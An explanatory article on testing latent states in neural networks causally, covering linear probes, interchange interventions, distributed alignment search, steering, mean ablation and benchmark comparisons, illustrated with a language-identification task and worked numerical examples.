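# Causal intervention on latent states in neural networks

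## What it means to test a latent state causally

In a causal intervention on a latent state, a researcher changes a quantity inside a running artificial neural network, keeps the input and weights fixed, and checks whether the output changes to match the new value. Researchers can often estimate such quantities from a network's internal activity, including the position in a board game, the language of a text or the emotion in a story. However, an accurate estimate does not show whether the network relies on that quantity to produce its output.

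### Inside the network

Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a series of layers then updates. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this changing vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts read the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the outputs added so far.

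After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from input to logits is called a forward pass. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, only the last token of the prompt has access to all the others, and the next token is predicted from its position. This position is therefore a natural place to look for a latent state and to change one.

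Many earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. LSTMs, a common variety, also carry a second vector called the memory cell. Whatever such a network retains of earlier words has to pass through these vectors, so an edit at one step can affect everything that follows. Edits to a transformer may not last, because the tokens of the passage stay available throughout the run, and a layer above the edit can attend back to them and recompute the old value.

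A latent state is a quantity that researchers think a network carries in its internal activity. A readout estimates the state from that activity, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted on labelled examples. An edit is a deliberate change to internal activity during a run. The edited run is the recipient, and if the replacement activity comes from another run, that run is the donor. Names vary. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses "base" for the recipient's input and "source" for the donor's.

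### A table of four languages

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) presents a benchmark whose prompts illustrate these terms. One prompt opens with a table that pairs Finnish with W, Japanese with K, Swedish with V and Turkish with Z. Three sentences in Japanese follow, and then the question "What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage?" The right answer is K. Nothing in the prompt labels the passage as Japanese, so the network has to work out the passage's language, which is the latent state, before it can look up the letter.

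The donor run uses a Swedish passage, and its prompt has its own table with newly assigned letters, in which Swedish might be paired with R. The researcher copies the activity that supposedly carries the language from the donor into the recipient, whose prompt still holds the Japanese text and the original table. If the network uses this activity as its record of the language, it should now answer V, the letter for Swedish in the recipient's table. V is the wrong answer for the recipient's prompt, and it also differs from the donor's answer, R. To produce V, the network must look up the new language in the recipient's table. If the edit had only carried over the donor's answer, the recipient's output would shift towards R.

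The prediction also extends to other questions placed after the same table and passage. The edited network should output "Swedish" when the question is which language the passage is in, but its answer to whether the passage contains a question mark should not change. If the instruction is to treat the language as Swedish and give the symbol, the answer is V with or without the edit, because the prompt supplies the language.

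### Three arrangements behind one readout

Suppose a probe predicts the language of the passage correctly almost every time. At least three arrangements inside the network would produce that accuracy, and the edit to Swedish distinguishes between them.

| Arrangement | What happens inside the network | Readout after the edit | Symbol after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used state | passage → language → symbol; the readout taps the language | Swedish | V |
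| Unused copy | passage → language → symbol, and passage → copy; the readout taps the copy | Swedish | K |
| Correlate | passage → script and spelling; the readout taps these | Swedish | usually K, but V if the network has yet to infer the language from them |

It is easy to build a network with an unused copy of a value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds the full sum *i* + *j* + *k*. The output weights are 0 for the first two units and 1 for the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), a probe on the first unit reads 3, the correct partial sum, and the probe is correct for every other input too. Setting that unit to 9 leaves the output at 6. A result like this shows only that the network does not use the tested location.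 In the language task, if the network answered K after the edit, it could be using a second record of the language stored elsewhere.

The correlate is more likely to mislead. Languages have characteristic letters and scripts, so a probe trained only on ordinary passages can succeed by tracking those instead of the language. An edit along the probe's direction then changes the network's representation of the script. Late in the network, this might change the characters the model uses to continue the passage while leaving the symbol at K. Early on, while the network is still inferring the language from the script, the same edit could yield V, and a researcher would attribute to the language an effect that began with the script. Distinguishing language from script requires inputs that break their usual pairing, such as Japanese written in Latin letters.

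### What the do-operator adds

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing a value and setting it. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) illustrates it with an example in which the weather influences the forecast, and both influence whether an employee takes an umbrella to work. Umbrellas are rare on days with a sunny forecast, partly because those days tend to be sunny. The expression do(forecast = sun) means that someone forces the weather station to announce sun whatever the weather. This removes the link from weather to forecast and leaves every other link intact, so any remaining difference in umbrella use is due to the forecast. In the language task, the passage corresponds to the weather. Swedish passages cause both a Swedish readout and the letter V, so the two occur together in all three arrangements. Under do(language =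 Swedish), with a Japanese passage still in the prompt, they occur together only if the edited activity affects the answer.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of such a change as

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

where *x* is the input, *z* the internal component, *z*₁ its natural value, *z*₂ the value the researcher imposes, and *m* some measure of the output. IE is short for indirect effect, the part of the input's influence that travels through *z*. The choice of *m* matters. If *m* is the probability of K, a network that uses the state gives an effect near 1, but so does a network that the edit has simply broken. If *m* is the probability of V, the effect should approach −1, and a broken network has no particular reason to produce that.

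In a clinical trial, researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher can run a network on the same sentence under any intervention. The comparison for a single prompt is therefore exact, but it remains uncertain whether the edit set the quantity the researcher intended.

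### From probing to intervention

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice of training classifiers on internal representations to 2015 work on word vectors. According to Belinkov, early studies largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. When a network of the same design was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, probe accuracy was 82.9 percent. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to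 the low sixties.

Some of the first edits to latent states were computed from probes. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied how an LSTM tracks whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Probes predicted the subject's number from the hidden state and the memory cell at each step. The researchers then adjusted those vectors just after the subject, using the probe's gradient, the direction in which its estimate changes fastest. The network chose the correct verb form much more often after this edit, so in this case the probe had found something the network used.

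In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context, and found that deleting a property that a probe can detect does not always harm word prediction. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected out the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on the remainder. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the original probe was 92.3 percent accurate, and the deletion reduced BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7 percent. A probe for the beginnings of phrases was 85.1 percent accurate, compared with 59.3 percent for guessing, but deleting that information left word prediction almost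 unchanged, at 94.2 percent compared with 94.0 percent before.

In the runs just described, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with less than half a point for random directions, so the information seems to play a small part there. For grammatical dependency labels, the method removed 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7.1 percent. Deleting as many random directions lowered it to 12.3 percent, so the result is weak evidence that the labels themselves matter.

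Deletion also lets researchers predict only that performance will get worse. Replacing a value allows a more specific prediction, and two lines of work from 2020 and 2021 used this approach. Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from medicine, where it can separate a drug's direct effect on a disease from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for the drug's side effects. They treated single neurons and attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model, as mediators, the role aspirin plays in the drug example. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find one neuron's share of that shift, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". Relatively few components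 accounted for much of the effect.

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, which requires more than measuring a state's influence. The researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm, then matches its variables to places in the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes *x* + *y* + *z* by first computing *x* + *y* at a certain location. An interchange intervention takes the activity at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). The output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the hypothesis stands only if the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs. The language test has the same form, with "identify the language, then look up its row" as the algorithm.

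Recent studies still find that information a probe can read from a network may have little effect on the network's behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. It found that many task variables were linearly readable, but that removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe gives weight to have little effect on the behaviour it predicts.

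### Four questions for a full test

If the edit changed the state as intended, a readout should now return Swedish. Preferably, this readout was not used to design the edit. Without this check, an unchanged answer could mean either that the network does not use the state or that the edit failed to set it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses "completeness" to mean how fully an edit makes the intended change.

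To test whether later computation used a change to a latent state, researchers must specify which behaviour they are measuring. In an experiment from *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a language model was reasoning in writing about several candidate answers, and the researchers replaced its internal state with a donor state just before it mentioned one of them. The next mention switched to the donor's candidate in 70 percent of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when nothing was edited. The replaced activity strongly affected the next mention but had almost no effect on the final answer, so whether the model "uses" it depends on which behaviour is measured.

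A causal test should check whether the effect is specific. Editing the language value should change the symbol and the name of the language, but not the answer about the question mark. If all three change, the edit may have altered far more than the language.

The edit itself could produce the result by damaging the computation. If the damage left the choice among the four letters to chance, V would come up a quarter of the time. An unedited run hardly ever gives V, so comparing the two would overstate the latent state's effect by about 25 percentage points. Mazaheri therefore compares the rate of V with the rate of W and Z, the two wrong letters that the edit gives no reason to expect.

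## Finding the state and writing a new value into it

Before editing a latent state, a researcher must choose a layer, a token position and a set of directions in the activation there, and then decide what to write along those directions. The residual stream of a mid-sized language model has thousands of dimensions at every position, and a single state may occupy only a few of them. Researchers mostly look for the relevant directions with linear probes, differences between class means, or distributed alignment search.

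### Probes and class means

For a state with several values, a linear probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ for each value *k* from an activation *h*. The value with the highest score is the probe's estimate. If there are only two values, the estimate changes fastest along the direction *w*₁ − *w*₂.

Class means can be computed without training. The researcher averages the activations of the Swedish passages, does the same for the Japanese ones, and subtracts one average from the other. A state with more than two values gives several such differences, which together span a subspace. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to track a state with a visible part and one hidden bit. They built a rank-16 subspace of a 3,584-dimensional residual stream from the differences between the mean activations for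 the two values of the bit.

A linear probe and the difference between class means can give different directions for the same state. Suppose one dimension of the activation holds *s* + *n*, where *s* is the state and *n* is unrelated noise, and a second dimension holds only *n*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to recover *s* exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The class means differ only in the first dimension, so their direction is (1, 0). When the state changes naturally, only the first dimension changes, but an edit along the probe's direction would also change the second. However, the mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so it will include length if the Swedish passages in the sample are longer.

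### Distributed alignment search

Probes and class means are fitted to labels, regardless of how the network uses the activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions along which swapping activation values between inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

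Their simplest illustration is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that answers "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units hold

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and the answer is "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that *h*₁ holds the first input. With (0, 1) as the recipient's input and (1, 1) as the donor's, copying *h*₁ across should turn the answer from "false" to "true". The donor's *h*₁ is 0.60 and the recipient's *h*₂ is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network does carry the first input, but spread over both units. Rotating the two coordinates by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂, and exchanging the first of these produces the right answer for every pair of inputs.

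DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. As in any test of causal abstraction, the researcher starts from a candidate algorithm and matches one of its variables to a place in the network, here with a chosen number of dimensions. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm's answer with the donor's value of the variable becomes the label *c*. The network then runs on the recipient's input with the activation

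*h*′ = *R*ᵀ[(*I* − *D*)*Rr* + *DRd*]

where *r* and *d* are the recipient's and the donor's activations, *R* is the rotation, and *D* keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts *R*, and nothing else, to make the labels more probable. In a form close to the one that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use, the objective to minimise is

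*L*(*R*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *h*′ᵢ)

over *N* pairs, where *x*ᵢ is the recipient's input. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the edited network gives the same output as the edited algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The hypothesis that the network computes the equality of each pair separately reached an IIA of 100 percent in the first layer, while the best assignment of the two variables to groups of individual neurons reached 73 percent. DAS did not confirm every hypothesis it was given. When the hypothesis was that the network stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, DAS could also raise IIA on untrained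 networks with very large hidden layers.

A subspace can score perfectly as one variable and still represent something else. The second experiment used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. A second search inside that subspace split it into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. The network was storing the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network.

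In the original method, the researcher sets the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. The researcher still has to choose the layer and token position.

### Fixing the choices before the test

Each of these choices can inflate the result by chance. Suppose a researcher tests an edit in 64 layers, it has no true effect in any of them, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3 percentage points. The largest of the 64 measurements will average about 7 points. If the researcher reported only that measurement, it would look like an effect at a particular layer. Choosing the subspace adds another way to inflate the result, especially in DAS, which trains on the same quantity it is scored on. For the two experiments above, Geiger and colleagues report the best score from three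 runs on training data.

The remedy is to choose where to intervene using one set of examples and measure the effect on another. Shih and colleagues estimated their subspace on a calibration split, chose the layer and position on a validation split, and reported results on a third set. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes training, validation and public test sets, as well as a private test set. In one task, the private sentences contain names and objects that appear in none of the public ones.

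Mazaheri chose layer 39 of a 64-layer model by screening layers on 20 examples, and chose an attention head by screening heads on 25. On the 25 examples used for selection, copying the donor's activation at layer 39 produced the predicted letter 40 percentage points more often than the average unpredicted wrong letter. The difference was 36 points on 55 other examples, so selection had not created the effect. This comparison does not show that layer 39 was the best choice, since a different screen could have picked another layer.

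The dose, meaning how strong or how extensive an edit is, needs the same treatment, because a researcher who saw the results first could pick whichever dose suited the claim. In Mazaheri's experiments, copying the activation at the last token alone raised the predicted letter's excess by 2.5 points, which was within the noise. Copying it at four tokens raised the excess by 12.5 points, and at twelve tokens by 34. Meanwhile, the share of prompts on which the model still gave its original correct answer fell from 90 to 55 percent.

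### Control tasks and permuted labels

A probe can be accurate because the activation carries the state, or because the probe has learned to work out the answer from other information in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the second possibility matters. In the ordinary task, a probe labels each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label from the same set and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled as a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

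They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent network that produces a vector for each word in its context:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on grammar, but the largest could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. Comparing accuracy with the control task also affects which layer a researcher would search for the state. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent). But the gap between their accuracy on grammar and on the control task was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer's lead may therefore come from easier access to each word's identity.

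Two later papers objected to this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one label in the control task. The ideal solution is a lookup table that gives unseen words the most common label, which makes the task unlike any real linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.5 percent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its part-of-speech score. It was the least selective probe in the paper by the control-task measure, although the paper's other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The activation contains the word's identity, so the control score depends partly on how easily a probe can read that identity, whereas the measure assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

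A control is more informative when it isolates the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, their average lead was 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B.

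Shuffling the labels also gives a baseline for the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. Mazaheri's probe had to pick the passage's language from 20, so guessing should be right 5 percent of the time. When Mazaheri shuffled the labels and chose a layer by the same rule, the probe was right 9 percent of the time. With the real labels, it was right 57.5 percent of the time when the prompt asked about a question mark and 80.8 percent when it asked for the language. For those figures, Mazaheri chose the layer on an inner split of the training examples. Without that precaution, they were about 64 and 84 percent.

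### When the readout saturates

A readout can also point to the wrong layer if its scale has little room left near the top. Mazaheri used a readout that converts an activation from any layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and measured how highly the name of the language ranked. One version of the measure is the percentile rank

*R* = 1 − *n* / (*V* − 1)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 248,320, and *n* is the number of tokens that score higher. Another version is logarithmic, *L* = −log₁₀(1 + *n*).

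Suppose an edit in an early layer reduces the number of tokens ranked above "Swedish" from 50,000 to 25,000. That raises *R* by 0.10 and *L* by 0.30. An edit in a later layer reduces the number from 1,000 to zero, which raises *R* by only 0.004 but *L* by 3. The early edit has the larger effect by percentile rank (*R*), even though it leaves "Swedish" far from being the model's best guess, while the later edit has the larger effect by the logarithmic measure (*L*).

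The same thing happened in the experiment. Mazaheri copied activity from the donor at one layer and read the donor's language three to five layers higher:

| Copied activity | Change in *R* | Change in *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 39 | 0.014 | 1.91 |
| Residual stream, layer 48 | 0.106 | 0.91 |
| Attention output, layer 39 | 0.0135 | 1.62 |
| Attention output, layer 48 | 0.0141 | 0.06 |

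By percentile rank, the effect is largest at layer 48, and the attention outputs of layers 39 and 48 look equally important. On the logarithmic measure, the effect is largest at layer 39, and that layer's attention output moves the readout about 25 times as far as layer 48's does. The two measures also gave different peaks when Mazaheri made no edit and compared prompts that need the language with prompts that ask about a question mark. The difference in the readout peaked at layer 26 by percentile rank and at layer 41 on the logarithmic measure.

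The model's answers, which do not depend on either scale, support the later location. Copying the residual stream began to produce the predicted letter at layer 36, and the effect levelled off between layers 39 and 45. A researcher using only the percentile rank might have edited layer 26, where copying had no detectable effect on the answer.

### The edits and their formulas

Researchers can test whether a state is sufficient for a behaviour by writing in a new value and checking whether the behaviour expected from that value appears. To test whether the state is necessary, they remove the value and check whether the behaviour is lost. In the formulas below, *r* is the recipient's activation, *d* is the donor's and *h*′ is the result. *P* is the matrix that projects onto the chosen subspace. For a single direction *u* of length 1, *Pr* = (*u* · *r*)*u*.

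**Whole replacement** copies the donor's entire activation at one location:

*h*′ = *d*

Replacing the whole activation at a location with the donor's tests whether the contents of that location are sufficient, but it also copies everything else the donor had computed there. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) measured the effect on questions such as what colour coconuts are, with four colours listed under arbitrary letters. The state of interest is the position of the correct option. If the donor's correct option is fourth, the edited model should choose the fourth letter in the recipient's list. In pairs where that letter differed from the donor's, whole replacement made Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, choose the intended letter 45.5 percent of the time and the donor's own letter 13.6 percent of the time. When only a 16-dimensional DAS subspace was exchanged,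 the model chose the intended letter 77.3 percent of the time and the donor's letter 5.3 percent of the time.

Replacing the whole activation can also have almost no effect on a behaviour that the donor performs. Shih and colleagues gave models examples of a task, such as translating English to Spanish, with the answers shuffled, then replaced the activation at the last token with the one from a correctly ordered prompt. Replacing it at one layer achieved less than 2 percent of the improvement from replacing it at that layer and every later one. A null result at one location is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the state.

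**Interchange within a subspace** takes the donor's coordinates inside the subspace and leaves the recipient's everywhere else:

*h*′ = *r* + *P*(*d* − *r*)

This is the DAS edit in shorter notation. It tests whether the subspace is sufficient, and it also transfers anything else the subspace contains, such as the two word identities in BERT.

**Adding a mean difference** replaces the single donor with averages over examples that have the old value *a* and the new value *b*:

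*h*′ = *r* + *P*(*μ*_b − *μ*_a)

Without the projection *P*, the edit adds the whole difference. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one donor but keeps features that usually accompany the new value. Shih and colleagues found that replacing the recipient's entire activation with the mean for the new state worked no better than this edit in their 16-dimensional subspace.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used a mean difference to change which step a network carries out. Their looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, follows a list of relations from one entity to the next. They averaged the difference between a relation's activation when the network was about to use it and its activation two passes later. When they substituted the later activation, the network skipped the relation and got only 9.4 percent of steps right. Adding the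 mean difference restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4 percent. They estimated the difference at positions 5 to 11 and tested it at position 14.

**Steering** adds a direction *v* at a strength *α* that the researcher chooses:

*h*′ = *r* + *αv*

Steering adds a vector *αv* to the activation to test whether a push in the direction *v* is sufficient to change the behaviour. A mean difference can supply *v*, but *α* need not match the size of a natural change. In the task experiments of Shih and colleagues, the effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had little effect. Success at such strengths does not show that the edit wrote the value the network would normally hold, and the edit may push the activation outside its natural range.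 Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference and DAS edits can also push activations outside that range.

**Projecting out** removes the recipient's coordinates in the subspace:

*h*′ = *r* − *Pr*

Projecting out a direction tests whether it is necessary for an effect, but also removes part of every other quantity whose direction overlaps with it. Mazaheri copied the donor's activation at layer 39, then projected out a direction for the donor's language. The predicted letter became 11 to 19 percentage points less frequent, depending on how recipients and donors were paired. The directions for the 20 languages overlapped heavily, with an average cosine of 0.50, where 0 would mean no overlap and 1 the same direction. But when Mazaheri removed only the part of the direction that the other 19 did not share, the loss was still 13 to 21 points. In one set of runs, the loss grew from 6 to 12.5,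 15 and 19 points as Mazaheri removed a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the original direction.

**Replacement by a mean** is another test of necessity:

*h*′ = *μ*

Here *μ* is the average activation over many prompts. Replacing the recipient's activation with *μ* keeps what the prompts have in common, such as their format, and removes what is specific to the recipient. The average should exclude the recipient, because including it would pull the edited activation towards its old value. A gentler version, *h*′ = *r* + *P*(*μ* − *r*), replaces only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace.

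Mazaheri compared mean replacement with setting the activation to zero, again at layer 39:

| Question | No edit (%) | Mean (%) | Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | 98 | 38 | 54 |
| Give the language's symbol | 96 | 84 | 32 |
| Is there a question mark? | 92 | 100 | 42 |

Setting the activation to the mean lowered accuracy on the two questions that need the language and slightly raised it on the one that does not. Setting it to zero made accuracy much worse on all three. A researcher who had looked only at the two questions that need the language would have mistaken this general damage for evidence about language.

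### One recipient and one donor

The differences are easy to see in an activation with only two dimensions. Let the recipient be *r* = (3, 1) and the donor *d* = (−1, 4), and suppose a search has found the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6) for the state. The recipient's coordinate along *u* is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. The donor's is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.6. An interchange along *u* therefore moves the recipient by −1.4 in that direction:

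(3, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.88, 0.16)

The table also gives the coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), which stands for everything else in the activation. Mean replacement uses an assumed average activation of (1, 2).

| Edit | Result | Along *u* | Perpendicular to *u* | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Whole replacement | (−1, 4) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
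| Interchange along *u* | (1.88, 0.16) | 1.6 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| Steering, *α* = −1.4 | (1.88, 0.16) | 1.6 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| Steering, *α* = −5 | (−1, −2) | −2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Projecting out *u* | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Replacement by the mean | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Whole replacement and interchange write the same value of the state. But whole replacement also moves the perpendicular coordinate by 4.8, more than three times as far as it moves the state, so a change in the output could come from either movement.

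Steering at −1.4 matches the interchange only because the strength was chosen for this recipient and donor. For another recipient at (1, 0), whose coordinate along *u* is 0.8, an interchange with the same donor would raise the coordinate to 1.6, but steering at −1.4 would lower it to −0.6. Steering at −5 moves the first recipient as far as whole replacement does, but only along *u*, and ends well past the donor's value. Projecting out *u* sets the coordinate to 0. If the coordinate usually lies between 1.6 and 3.0, then 0 is unusual, and the network may not treat it as missing information.

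### Writing a value without a donor

Interchange can only write values that occur in some other run. PSI, a method from Muratore and Mathis, lets the researcher specify a value directly. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how an exchange should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four letters in order and states that the recipient run should take on the donor run's preference among the positions. PSI doesn't require the correct answers or a full algorithm for the task.

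The model's current preference comes from its own probabilities. If it gives the second letter a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, the list holds 0.85 of the total. Dividing by 0.85 gives the preference *q* = (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). For a requested preference *q*\*, the edit is

*h*′ = *r* + *A*ᵀ*ζ*, with *ζ* = *G*[lo(*q*\*) − lo(*q*)]

where the rows of *A* span the subspace, lo converts a preference into log-odds relative to the last answer in the list, and *G* is a learned matrix. The edit grows with the gap between the request and what the model already prefers, and vanishes if there is no gap. To keep the dose within bounds, Muratore and Mathis shrink any edit longer than a set limit. For the multiple-choice task, that limit is the 95th percentile of the distances between activations of randomly paired training prompts.

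*A* and *G* are trained together. One part of the objective measures how well the subspace transfers preferences between real prompts, as in DAS. The other measures how well it carries out requests, half of which are taken from other prompts and half drawn at random from all possible preferences. Compared with training for transfer alone, training for both lowered interchange accuracy by 1.9 points and raised success on requests by 7.9 points.

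On new multiple-choice prompts, Gemma 2 2B gave the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time, more often than after an interchange with the donor whose preference was closest to the request. The same kind of edit in a DAS subspace of equal size succeeded 81.7 percent of the time. In the arithmetic task, the state was whether a two-digit addition carries a one, and each request was for the sum with or without the carry. The edit succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for donor interchange and 50 percent for chance.

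Arithmetic was difficult partly because the edit moved probability away from both listed sums. When the model had to choose between the two, it picked the requested one about 93 percent of the time, but when it answered freely, it often wrote some other number. A variant trained to keep probability on the two sums produced the requested one in 75.0 percent of free answers.

The method can also target mixtures that no prompt in the data produces, such as an even split between two letters. Muratore and Mathis measured the distance between the target and resulting preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.10 with their method, 0.18 with the closest donor and 0.44 without an edit. Because the training directly rewards the target output, success shows that the subspace can control the answer, but not that the network normally stores the position there.

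### How well current methods locate a variable

MIB compares methods on variables from several tasks. In one addition example, the recipient prompt is 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the donor prompt is 30 + 47, which does not. Replacing the recipient's carry with the donor's should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark leaves out pairs that the model gets wrong without an edit.

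The table gives IIA for Llama 3.1 8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. All the methods except the whole activation and the random subspace use training data to select or construct the directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The results for PSI and the random subspace come from Muratore and Mathis, and the rest come from Mueller and colleagues.

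| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 51 (51) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
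| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| PSI | 80 (91) | 80 (92) | 52 (64) | 54 (63) |

These scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of a random subspace, because an intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is sometimes correct. In a third of the colour pairs, the donor and recipient have the correct option in the same position, so the answer should not change. In half of the city pairs, the question is about something other than the country, so the answer should also stay the same. DAS's best score for the country is 64 percent, only 13 points above a random subspace, while its score for the position in colour questions is 91 percent, 58 points above.

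Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the best of the methods they tested and that SAE features are no better than ordinary neurons. PSI appears to lead in some columns partly because it had more training and more varied donors. With equal training on the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B, PSI scored 90.2 percent and DAS scored 91.7 percent.

DAS usually trains a subspace to produce the correct answer, even though the model's own answer may be wrong. Muratore and Mathis compared these two training targets on science questions that Gemma 2 2B sometimes gets wrong. When the donor's answer was wrong, a subspace trained on the model's own answers made the recipient give that wrong answer in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

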